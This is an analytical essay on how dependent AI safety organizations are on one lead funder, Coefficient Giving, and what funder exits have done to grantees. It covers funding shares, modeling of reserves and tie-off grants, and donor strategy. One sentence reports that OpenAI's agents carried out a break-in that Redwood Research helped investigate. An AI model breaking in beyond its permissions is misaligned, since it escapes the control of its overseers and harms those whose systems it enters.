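Most direct evidence about lost grants comes from individual cases. In Ethiopia, the Family Guidance Association lost a five-year US government grant, which would have averaged $2 million a year, because it refused to comply with an American rule that restricts aid to foreign groups involved in abortion. People interviewed for *The U.S. Global Gag Rule in Ethiopia* said ten clinics would have closed without short-term money from the Dutch government. The loss came from a public political dispute, which gives sympathetic governments an obvious reason to step in, even if only temporarily. A foundation's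 change of strategy seldom gives them one.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies follows all the grantees affected by a reset and compares them with similar organizations that kept their funder. Without that comparison, researchers cannot separate the effects of the reset from those of a recession, a change in public policy or the grantees' existing problems.

Foundations rarely evaluate the effects of their exits. Only one of the exits Kibbe studied led to an evaluation, and the foundation did not share it externally. She called for a long-term study across many foundations. Four years later, Bissell and colleagues had still not seen a funder assess the effects one, two or five years after leaving a field. In March 2026, Jaime Vazquez told Grantmakers In Health that funders rarely measure the medium- and long-term effects of exits. Skillman has commissioned an outside evaluation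 of its exit, but the stated purpose is to learn how grantees experienced it and whether the foundation kept to its principles.

A better study is feasible because American private foundations list their grants in public tax returns. Researchers could use these returns to identify every organization a program was funding when a reset began, match each one with a nonprofit of similar size, age and income that relied on a different foundation, and follow both groups for at least five years. If average income fell by 30 percent among the reset's grantees and by 10 percent in the comparison group, the estimated effect of the reset would be a loss of 20 percentage points. Researchers would have to count closed organizations as having zero income, because dropping them would leave the worst outcomes out of the average.

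Choosing the comparison group would be the hardest part. Organizations in the same field are the most similar, but a reset can hurt them too by increasing competition for donors. Organizations in another field avoid this problem, but their income may have been growing or shrinking for unrelated reasons. Researchers could check for this by comparing the two groups' income in the years before the reset.

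## How dependent AI safety organizations are on one funder, and what its changes have done so far

AI safety organizations try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, mostly through technical research, policy work and training. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 percent of their philanthropic funding in 2025, which is more than any estimate of MacArthur's share in nuclear security. Coefficient's share may fall to just over half in 2026. It has never reset its AI strategy. It came closest in June 2024, when its main donor stopped funding several small areas, mostly outside AI safety.

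### The donors and the grantmakers

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff. They also co-founded Coefficient Giving, a separate organization that Tuna chairs. It researches causes, investigates possible grantees and recommends grants, as Tuna explained in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to a 2025 Coefficient newsletter.

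Coefficient's staff can be convinced that an organization deserves money and still be unable to fund it, because a program officer's recommendation becomes a grant only if a donor agrees to pay for it. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that it was becoming less true that the spread of grants across causes reflected "our leadership's unconstrained recommendations." Each donor has its own preferences, and money offered for one cause can't simply be moved to another.

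Good Ventures supplies a smaller share of Coefficient's money than it used to. Other donors supplied about 15 percent of the money Coefficient raised or directed in 2024. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that they supplied over $200 million of more than $1 billion in 2025, or about a fifth. These figures cover every cause, including global health and farm animals. Coefficient's first large joint fund with other donors was for lead poisoning, so Good Ventures may well supply more than four-fifths of Coefficient's money for AI safety.

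### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not expand into new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. Coefficient's totals imply that Good Ventures gave roughly $550 million that year, so the cuts probably came to less than $30 million a year. Good Ventures said it had already notified the grantees immediately affected. It apologized to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

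It did not publish a list of the sub-causes. A few months later, someone posted the question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The answers came mostly from groups working on wild animals and on farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects.

Good Ventures had also declined to fund research on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Berger said his staff had wanted to explore this area, so the field mainly lost grants it might have received later. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, nevertheless estimated that it had lost significant funding for its work on the subject because of the change.

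Some cuts are harder to trace to the announcement. Leaf, which runs programs for teenagers, said it was short of money partly because Coefficient had stopped funding community-building for high school students. Its director didn't say whether that policy came from Good Ventures or from Coefficient's own staff.

### Why it left

Good Ventures, whose donor is still living, said that it had expanded too quickly and that each new cause took up its leaders' time. It wanted to concentrate on work that those leaders felt more "bought in" to. It did not cite a poor evaluation, a missed target or an expired time limit. Berger had been Coefficient's chief executive since 2023, but Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, not Coefficient's staff.

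In replies to critics, Moskovitz said that grants used up his energy, attention and political influence as well as his money, and that he felt responsible for whatever he funded. After thinking about insects for a long time, he was still not convinced that they should get money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about the subject lead on it. He also said that he did not trust Coefficient's judgment enough to defer to it on every grant.

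Critics thought Moskovitz was mostly protecting his reputation. He accepted that this was part of it, but complained that readers kept reducing all his reasons to public relations. Reputation alone is a weak explanation, because Good Ventures kept funding AI safety, which had drawn much more hostile press coverage than shrimp welfare had.

He also avoided explaining specific decisions because he expected critics to use any details against him. This made it harder for others to replace the lost funding. Several people who wanted to help asked which areas had lost money, and had to piece the answer together from comments and rumors.

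Berger apologized to grantees for the surprise and for not anticipating it better at Coefficient. He also called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes, which at Coefficient includes AI safety. If the chief executive had not fully seen the change coming, a grantee was unlikely to learn of it by asking a program officer.

### What happened to the grantees that lost money

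Good Ventures let existing grants run to their planned end, so the notice grantees got depended on how long their grants had left. At least one organization, New York University's wild animal welfare program, also got a tie-off grant. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* describes the $200,000 the program received in July 2024 as an "exit grant."

| Organization | Share of income from Coefficient | Last promised money ran until |
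|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | About half | June 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80–90% | End of 2025 |
| NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program | Not published | August 2025 |

The Navigation Fund, a new foundation started by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, then made a non-binding commitment to support all the recurring grantees that Coefficient's farm animal program had to drop. It planned to maintain their funding through 2026, which gave the Shrimp Welfare Project about one more year of money.

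Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and carries out research on how wild animals live, had about two years to prepare and still planned deep cuts, mostly to its grants to university scientists. According to *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans*, it expected to spend $670,000 on these grants in 2025 instead of $2 million. The organization could keep most of its staff because researchers elsewhere took much of the loss. They had no relationship with Good Ventures and would not appear in a count of its former grantees.

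By late 2025, Wild Animal Initiative was planning to grow again. *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026* reports a 2025 budget of about $3.8 million and a target of $4.1 million for 2026, of which it still had to raise $267,000. The organization had won its first grants from foundations outside effective altruism and wanted to hire someone to find more, but it still relied heavily on a few donors within the movement.

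Other grantees replaced only part of the funding they had lost. The Navigation Fund covered Rethink Priorities' work on insects through 2026, but Rethink Priorities had no secure funding for its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals when it answered the forum thread. The Arthropoda Foundation, which formed to support scientists who study insect welfare, had not replaced all of those scientists' lost grants either.

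The Navigation Fund's commitment runs only to the end of 2026. The fund never promised to continue, and Wild Animal Initiative thought in 2024 that support for 2028 was less likely than not. The first two years therefore show that one sympathetic donor could make up for a small withdrawal of funding for a while, but not yet that these organizations can do without a funder of that size.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

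The best-known AI safety grantee to lose Good Ventures' support is Lightcone Infrastructure. It runs a conference venue in Berkeley and LessWrong, a website where many AI safety researchers publish and debate their ideas. In 2023, it received two years of funding totaling $2.96 million. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) shows that $370,000 of this was already an exit grant for work other than LessWrong and new projects.

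Good Ventures then stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone, according to a Lightcone statement that appears in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*. Lightcone believed that most of Coefficient's AI safety staff thought LessWrong was well worth funding. It may have overestimated their support, but if it was right, that support was not enough to keep the funding available. Lightcone had also lost another of its three largest funders, so the only one left was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

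Lightcone Infrastructure turned to the public for donations. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1.46 million raised toward a goal of $2 million, almost exactly the yearly average of the 2023 grants. Few organizations could do the same, because few run a website that thousands of potential donors use.

In July 2026, Lightcone launched a platform on which several donors fund projects with the help of independent evaluators. The launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, tentatively listed about $5 million from Moskovitz, whose foundation had refused to support Lightcone two years earlier. The money is for other projects, though Lightcone charges a fee of up to 3 percent.

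### The partial reversal in 2025

On October 1, 2025, about 15 months after the exits, Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of grants for right-of-center AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future. He didn't expect this to change much in practice, because Coefficient was working with more donors and wanted to hear about good opportunities whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

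The reversal did not include wild animals, and it came too late to restore the funding that digital minds researchers had expected in 2024, although other funders had entered the field by then. Longview has run a private fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on the welfare of AI systems.

A donor can return to a subject almost as quickly as it leaves because so few people need persuading. That is an advantage, but grantees can't plan on it. When Good Ventures left, it gave no date for reconsidering, and the new policy included no commitment to a particular amount.

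### How much of the field's money comes from Coefficient

The most complete recent count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1. Manifund, a platform where donors choose among public proposals, describes many of its figures as best guesses. The 2026 column mixes grants already made with funders' targets for the year.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
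|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient's share** | **72%** | **54%** |

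If Coefficient had left in 2025, the other funders would have needed to give 3.6 times as much to keep the total unchanged. On the 2026 figures, they would need to give 2.2 times as much.

The 2025 share is fairly robust. Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, and some of that money may not have gone to AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building, which would make Coefficient's share 69 percent.

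The 2026 share is much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 1. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62 percent. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from a recruitment page Longview has since taken down. If Longview also gave no more than it did in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 68 percent, and the field would be almost as dependent as before.

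Manifund also counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. Removing all of BlueDot's $11 million would change the 2026 share by less than half a percentage point. The count leaves out AI companies' own safety research and most government funding, so the shares describe philanthropy, not all spending on AI safety.

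### Can the other funders replace it?

Donors listed separately in the table may depend on the same fortune. Moskovitz became SFF's second funder in 2026 and is providing $29 million (46 percent) of the $63 million in its main round. An organization with grants from both Coefficient and SFF used to have two independent sources of money, but both now depend partly on him. The organization still has some protection, because SFF's evaluators may favor a project that Coefficient rejects, but it would lose that protection if he gave less to both.

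A grantee also has to be able to reach the other funders, and most of the large ones look for projects themselves and don't take general applications. The six that take them expect to give about $142 million in 2026, a seventh of Coefficient's expected total. About $34 million of the $142 million comes from Moskovitz.

Other funders' priorities and independence rules further limit where organizations can seek money. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe. It also refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and some organizations with similar rules may not want a grant from the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient, also concerned about such conflicts, said in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default give any shares they receive from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity. This keeps its AI policy funding free of a financial stake in those companies.

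Much more money may arrive soon. In the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger discussed an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give almost $40 billion to all causes. Berger said he had basically no idea how much of this would go to Coefficient.

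New donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but perhaps not on Coefficient. A Coefficient recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argues that most of the new money is held up because only a tiny number of advisers can identify good projects. Coefficient expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If many donors follow the same advisers, a shift in those advisers' theory of change could affect all of a grantee's income at once.

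### How exposed individual organizations are

Few AI safety organizations publish what share of their income comes from each funder. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, emphasizes the variety of its supporters. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five sources for the money committed in 2025: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

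The announcement does not list each funder's contribution. Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in 2025, and SFF recommended $34 million across 88 grants, both averaging less than $400,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's fund started with a little over $10 million for all its grantees and now seems to be closing. Unless one of these gave FAR.AI far more than usual, or the Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a very large grant, most of the $30 million probably came from Coefficient, which would make it FAR.AI's lead funder even though five funders contributed.

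Coefficient has supplied at least 36 percent of BlueDot's funding, by a rough calculation from figures BlueDot has published. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised $71 million in total.

Several research organizations are growing quickly on Coefficient's money. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, more than twice that in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The growth followed progress in AI and a change of leadership in March 2025, when Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient's president, took over its AI work. She greatly expanded the program, whereas new leaders at the Ford and Hewlett foundations closed programs.

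| Organization | Recent Coefficient grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Starting a new organization for alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years | Expanding research on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Roughly tripling its capacity to track AI progress |

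Redwood's grant is worth at least $35 million a year, about as much as SFF recommended for all its grantees combined in 2025. Coefficient's staff also encourage their strongest grantees to plan larger budgets, with higher salaries and more computing power. This makes sense if transformative AI may arrive within a few years, as Coefficient now thinks possible. Coefficient also expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be large enough to use the new money well. If those donors arrive more slowly than expected, organizations that have already hired in anticipation will need Coefficient to keep funding them.

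Redwood and Epoch have been promised grants for two or three years, so they would have time to adjust even to a sudden change of strategy, provided that Coefficient honors the grants. But the amounts at stake are far larger than in 2024. If Good Ventures again cut just under 10 percent of a focus area, and that area were AI safety, the loss could approach $100 million a year, which is as much as Macroscopic expects to give to all its causes this year.

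### Programs that moved or closed in 2026

On September 4, Coefficient transferred its grant program for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot, along with money to support it. Applicants can now ask BlueDot for up to $200,000, and decisions take 12 days on average. Coefficient still pays for at least part of the program, but new people judge the applications. The program now also depends on BlueDot remaining stable as it grows from 20 people to about 50.

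The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, closed in August. It had given $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. Its managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. The fund is spending about $2.8 million on existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and giving $900,000 to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor had reported no grants by November 1, so Manifund could not tell whether it was supporting the same kinds of people.

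Other funders changed course more quietly. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, and the Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowships while it reassesses them. The Navigation Fund, which rescued the animal welfare groups, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. It seems not to have done so, and the announcement is no longer on its website.

Staff changes may slow grants even when a program survives. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. Schmidt Sciences had closed three calls for AI safety proposals by August and had promised summer decisions on two of them. By November 1 it had announced no awards from the three calls and had not named Belinsky's successor.

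## What an AI safety organization should infer

Coefficient has never reset its AI strategy, and its AI budget is growing quickly. An AI safety organization might still conclude from the history of other foundations that it should prepare to lose its main funder. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Lead funders often change strategy within the lifetime of the organizations they support.
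2. Many AI safety organizations depend on one funder.
3. Staff and projects shaped to one funder's theory of change are hard to sell to another.
4. Other funders will not fill the gap in time.

If all four are true, a reset could close an organization that had done everything its funder asked.

### How often resets come, and who depends on one funder

The Gates small-schools program and Hewlett's marketplace initiative each lasted about eight years, Ford's inequality strategy 11, and MacArthur's nuclear program more than three decades. An organization that hopes to last 20 years should take seriously the risk that a funder will change strategy. But these cases are well known partly because the foundations changed course, so they don't show how often foundations in general change course, and any yearly probability is a guess.

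An organization can also lose its lead funder without a reset. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, mentions grantees who were shocked when a grantmaker did not renew their funding, because earlier warnings about their performance had not got through.

The evidence of dependence is stronger. Coefficient provides just over half of the field's funding on the 2026 estimates, but its own grantees rely on it more heavily than that share suggests. According to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a post from late 2024, organizations that Good Ventures was willing to fund often got 80 percent of their money from it. The post called this "an extreme degree of centralisation." 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.

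### Why specialized work is hard to resell

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built on this in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the main work of resource dependence theory. They thought organizations mainly try to survive, which means satisfying whoever controls the resources they need. Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing Dependence on External Organizations* describes this as an argument against economists who assumed that corporations simply maximize profit. Dependence is greatest when a resource is vital, its supplier can decide freely who gets it, and there are few other suppliers. All three conditions apply to a nonprofit that gets most of its income from one foundation. *Lessons from Resource Dependence Theory for Contemporary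 Public and Nonprofit Management* recommends the theory to managers as a guide to such relationships.

A grantee can adapt by choosing projects its funder likes, and Coefficient Giving makes its preferences clear. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical research proposals, listed 21 research areas, starring the favorites and marking others with a dagger to warn applicants of a high bar. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems that Coefficient thinks nobody owns. Project Tailwind may well produce excellent organizations, but Kibbe's interviews suggested that organizations that owe their existence to one foundation have often struggled to find other donors.

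Economists call an investment relationship-specific when it is worth more inside one relationship than outside it. Suppose a lead funder pays $1 million a year for a team that has spent two years building tools for that funder's favorite research area. The next most interested funder would pay $400,000 a year. The $600,000 difference is close to what Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) called an appropriable quasi-rent.

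Once a supplier has made a specialized investment, the buyer can opportunistically threaten to leave unless the supplier lowers its price, which economists call a holdup. The comparison with a reset is imperfect because the foundation isn't bargaining for a better price. In some ways a reset is worse for the grantee, since a holdup usually doesn't end the relationship.

The theory also implies that people will specialize less if they expect to lose the benefit. Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, explains that buyers and suppliers who foresee the problem protect specialized investments with contract terms, backed by concern for their reputations. Even a five-year contract may not be enough, since some of Ford's BUILD grantees cut back early.

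It matters which of an organization's investments would be hard to use elsewhere. Individual skills in AI safety seem easy to take to another employer. Many of the people who joined government AI safety institutes came from nonprofits, and Coefficient once had to move quickly to fund two researchers leaving a major AI company because both had other offers, as 80,000 Hours reports. The team, its research agenda and its reputation with one group of grantmakers are harder to transfer.

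*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* provides the best available estimate of that difficulty. It guessed that organizations Good Ventures would not fund could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. It also estimated that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round, so a project might have needed to promise up to three times as much benefit per dollar to win a grant. These are one person's rough figures from before the recent growth in funding, but they support the premise that it is hard to find another funder for specialized work.

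### Whether other funders would arrive in time

Whether other funders can replace a lost grant depends on how many organizations lose their funding at once. When Good Ventures dropped several small areas in 2024, one sympathetic foundation could cover many of the losses in animal welfare for a while. If Coefficient left AI safety altogether, the remaining funders would have to more than double their giving to make up the loss.

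Closing one research area would fall somewhere in between. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a joint call for proposals with Macroscopic, is an example of a fast alternative source of funding. The two funders expected to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and promised final decisions within eight weeks, which is quick enough for an organization with a year's notice. But five organizations that each lost $2.1 million a year would need more than the whole sum to replace one year's income, even if their work fit the call.

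A shortage of grantmakers could also cause delays. 80,000 Hours warns that a second funder may say yes only after the opportunity has passed or the founder has taken another job. Grantmakers also have to ask why earlier funders turned a project down.

New donors could change the situation within a year or two. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the AI company Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety.

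The premise about timing is therefore the weakest of the four. It probably holds if a foundation exits suddenly and completely today, but probably not if the exit is small enough for grantees to survive until 2028.

### A worked example

The numbers below are assumptions, chosen to show how the risks combine.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Annual income and spending | $3 million |
| Share from the lead funder | 70 percent, or $2.1 million |
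| Chance of a reset each year | 8 percent |
| Reserve | $1.5 million |
| Tie-off grant after a reset | 12 months at the full rate |

With an 8 percent chance of a reset each year, the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34 percent. This result is sensitive to the yearly figure, which is the least certain input. A 4 percent yearly chance gives 18 percent over five years, and 15 percent gives 56 percent.

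After a reset, the tie-off grant replaces the lost income for 12 months. The $1.5 million reserve then covers the $2.1 million yearly gap for about 8.6 months. The organization runs out of money almost 21 months after the reset if it raises no new money and cuts no spending. La Piana thinks it often takes two years or more to replace lost funds, so this organization would fall just short.

The organization could close the difference by cutting its spending by 10 percent as soon as it heard the news. This would save $300,000 in each of the next two years and let it last the full 24 months. If it waited until the tie-off grant ended, it would have to cut 20 percent.

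New money would probably arrive gradually. The next table compares an organization that raises nothing with one whose new income grows steadily for 24 months, until it replaces the whole $2.1 million a year.

| | With the tie-off grant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No new money | Runs out after 20.6 months | Runs out after 8.6 months |
| Steady growth in new money | Does not run out | Runs out after about 11 months |

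With the tie-off grant and steady fundraising, the organization could save its new income in the first year, spend it in the second, and still have its full reserve at the end. The tie-off grant makes more difference than the reserve in this case, but of the two, the organization controls only the reserve.

### Two funders that may move together

Now suppose the organization has two major funders, each with the same 34 percent chance of a reset within five years. If they decide independently, the chance of losing both in that time is 0.34², or about 12 percent. The chance that both leave in the same year is only about 2 percent, so the organization would usually have some time to replace one before losing the other.

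If the two funders always leave together, the chance of losing both is 34 percent, the same as with one funder. Their decisions are probably only partly linked. If half of each funder's yearly risk comes from events that make both leave, such as a shared adviser changing their mind, the chance of losing both is about 21 percent.

Funders can change strategy together because they think alike or because their money comes from the same source. Julian Hazell, who heads AI strategy at Astralis, used to make grants at Coefficient. Grantmakers who trained together and read the same research may lose confidence in an approach at the same time, though Hazell's work history is not evidence that the two foundations will make the same mistakes.

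AI safety funding is increasingly tied to AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of these companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Redwood, for example, helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and the expected growth in funding for groups like it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic going public.

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, an organization with grants from both might lose much of its income in one crash. Chen asked several people how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One replied that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had estimated 10 percent, and that their own guess would have been higher. Another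 thought the loss of funding might matter less than it seems, because AI safety funding would be worth less if progress had stalled.

If two funders share a theory of change, a grantee dropped by one can more easily get funding from the other, but both are more likely to stop funding it at the same time. If they disagree, their decisions are more independent, but the grantee may have to redesign its work to move between them. The safest project is one that two funders value for different reasons. For example, one might fund a test of AI models to improve regulation and the other to improve research.

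### How AI safety differs from the earlier cases

Ford and Hewlett had successive presidents, whereas Moskovitz is a living donor. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times profile that gives his age as 42, so he could remain in charge for decades. That removes one common trigger for a reset, a new president, but leaves another, the donor changing his mind.

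Moskovitz has changed his mind about AI organizations before. He donated to OpenAI early on and then fell out with its leaders. He later invested in Anthropic and now says that it and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing." His concern about the race makes a complete exit from AI safety unlikely, but it could lead him to prefer campaigns for a slowdown over research that assumes rapid progress. That would be a reset for the researchers even if the total budget grew.

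A strategy reset is less likely to hurt grantees while the foundation's budget is growing, because the foundation can add new work without closing old programs. Donors gave only around $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours, a small fraction of what Coefficient alone gives now. Once a budget stops growing, the foundation has to choose between new work and existing programs.

Research directions in AI safety also go out of date faster than those in nuclear policy, where people worked for decades on stopping the production of weapons material. In a May 2026 discussion on Dan Braun's Shortform, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, had probably been bad for AI safety overall, and that its researchers could have done more good elsewhere. Redwood may compete with those researchers for grants, and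 other researchers disagree with him. But if respected people can reach this view about a large field, a specialized team could lose its funding even if its funder never formally changes strategy. However, researchers who have already changed direction several times may find it easier to do so again.

The availability of other jobs protects researchers more than it protects the organizations that employ them. A researcher who loses a nonprofit job may find another at an AI company or a government institute, so the field may lose less expertise than nuclear security did. But those jobs could also draw away so many staff that an organization collapses before its money runs out. If four of its ten researchers leave in the month after a foundation announces a reset, the other six may be unable to finish the project or persuade a new funder to support it. Researchers who join AI companies may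 continue to work on safety, but they will no longer be independent of those companies.

### What the organization can do beforehand

The obvious response is to find more funders, which takes money and attention from the work. Suppose the organization in the example hires a fundraiser for $150,000 a year, within its $3 million budget, who eventually brings in $300,000 a year from new donors. If the lead funder reduces its grant by the same amount, its share falls from 70 to 60 percent, and the reserve would last 10 months instead of 8.6. Adding $600,000 to the reserve instead would extend it to 12 months. The fundraiser might still be the better choice, because relationships with new donors could grow quickly after a reset.

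Small AI safety groups often receive grants that cover only the cost of the work, so they have little money left over. They can ask their lead funder to pay for fundraising while that funder is still committed to them. A funder that thinks its grantees rely on it too heavily has a reason to agree.

There is also a case for concentrating on one kind of income. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Beyond Sustainability* explains that nonprofits should, in theory, match their sources of income to the people who benefit from their work, though this makes them more vulnerable if a source ends. AI safety research mostly benefits the general public, which doesn't buy it, so donations are a natural source. Selling services to AI companies would diversify an organization's income but could make it harder to criticize those companies.

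A larger reserve helps whatever the reason for the loss of funding. But it leaves money unspent, which is a serious drawback if the next few years are the most important for AI safety. And a funder that sees $2 million in the bank may decide that another organization needs its grant more.

The economics of specialized investment most directly supports multiyear grants as a response. If a reset comes at a random point in a fixed three-year grant, the organization has 18 months of funding left on average. If the funder instead extends a three-year grant by a year every year, the organization always has between two and three years left. But the funder then commits money it might later want for an emergency or a better idea. A cheaper compromise is to promise a 12-month tie-off grant in the original agreement, so that the funder pays extra only if it leaves.

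Coefficient has a reason to agree. It wants talented people to leave good jobs and start new organizations, and they will be less willing to do so if it has a reputation for dropping grantees abruptly.

An organization can also plan how it would close. If it would need $500,000 for severance pay, leases and handing over its data, only $1 million of its reserve is available for continued work. In the example, it would have to start closing within about 18 months of the reset rather than 21. A team whose research question might be out of date in three years has good reason to plan for an orderly end, even if managers worry that discussing closure will frighten staff and donors.

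### Would two large funders be better than one?

Some people in effective altruism argue that donors should create a second grantmaker the size of Coefficient rather than double the existing one. If one funder dropped an organization, the other could take over most of its budget. Two separate teams would also probably miss fewer good projects than one.

The new money expected from AI companies' listings strengthens the argument. Coefficient gave just over $1 billion in 2025. Even if it doubled its giving every year, it would give only about $4 billion in 2027, roughly a tenth of what the listings might add to yearly giving. Pollard reports that Berger said in July he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role."

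One objection to a new foundation is that experienced grantmakers are scarce, so it would probably hire some from Coefficient. That would weaken Coefficient, and the hires would bring the same beliefs with them. The new foundation might also make worse grants at first, and the two would have to spend time making sure they didn't both fund the same work.

A more serious objection is that having several independent funders makes it easier for a harmful project to find support. If each funder has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous experiment, the chance that at least one of five independent funders will approve it is 41 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because one optimistic funder can support the project whatever the others decide.

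Adding independent funders also makes it more likely that someone will support a good project that most funders overlook. It is therefore most useful when the main danger is missing good ideas, and riskiest when a mistake could cause great harm. Funders can reduce the risk of harm by consulting each other before making risky grants, but if they consult on every grant, they will start to think alike. Two or three large funders that consult only on potentially dangerous projects seem better than one dominant funder or a hundred small ones that never talk.

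Good Ventures could instead endow an independent grantmaker, giving it a large sum once and leaving later decisions to others. Moskovitz said in 2024 that he had proposed this, but that his team had persuaded him the public would still hold him responsible for the grants. He did not rule out returning to the idea.

### What a small donor's gift buys

A gift to an organization with a large funder may partly replace that funder's money. Suppose Coefficient will reduce its grant to an organization by 80 cents for every dollar other donors give. A $10,000 donation then adds $2,000 to the organization's budget and leaves Coefficient $8,000 for something else, so the donor has mostly supported Coefficient's next-best grant. That may be fine if the donor trusts Coefficient's judgment, but not if they gave because they disagreed with it.

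A $10,000 donation raises the organization's budget by the full amount if the lead funder gives a fixed sum regardless of other income, or refuses to fund the work at all. The strongest opportunities may be among the projects the lead funder refuses, because the higher funding bar described in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* leaves better projects without money. But the funder may have had a good reason to refuse, so the donor needs to know why.

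These conditions change when a lead funder expands. In July, Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, and both organizations lowered their funding thresholds, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. A large funder that lowers its threshold pays for more of the good projects that small donors might otherwise have supported. A similar expansion in AI safety would make a small gift there less valuable, unless the donor found work that the large funder would not or could not support.

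A gift can be much more useful after a reset, when the lead funder no longer offsets it. In the example, the organization loses $175,000 a month after the tie-off grant ends, so $10,000 covers less than two days of the gap. Sixty donors giving that amount would supply the $600,000 it needs to last two years. One donation is unlikely to decide whether the organization survives, but it could be part of a group of donations that does.

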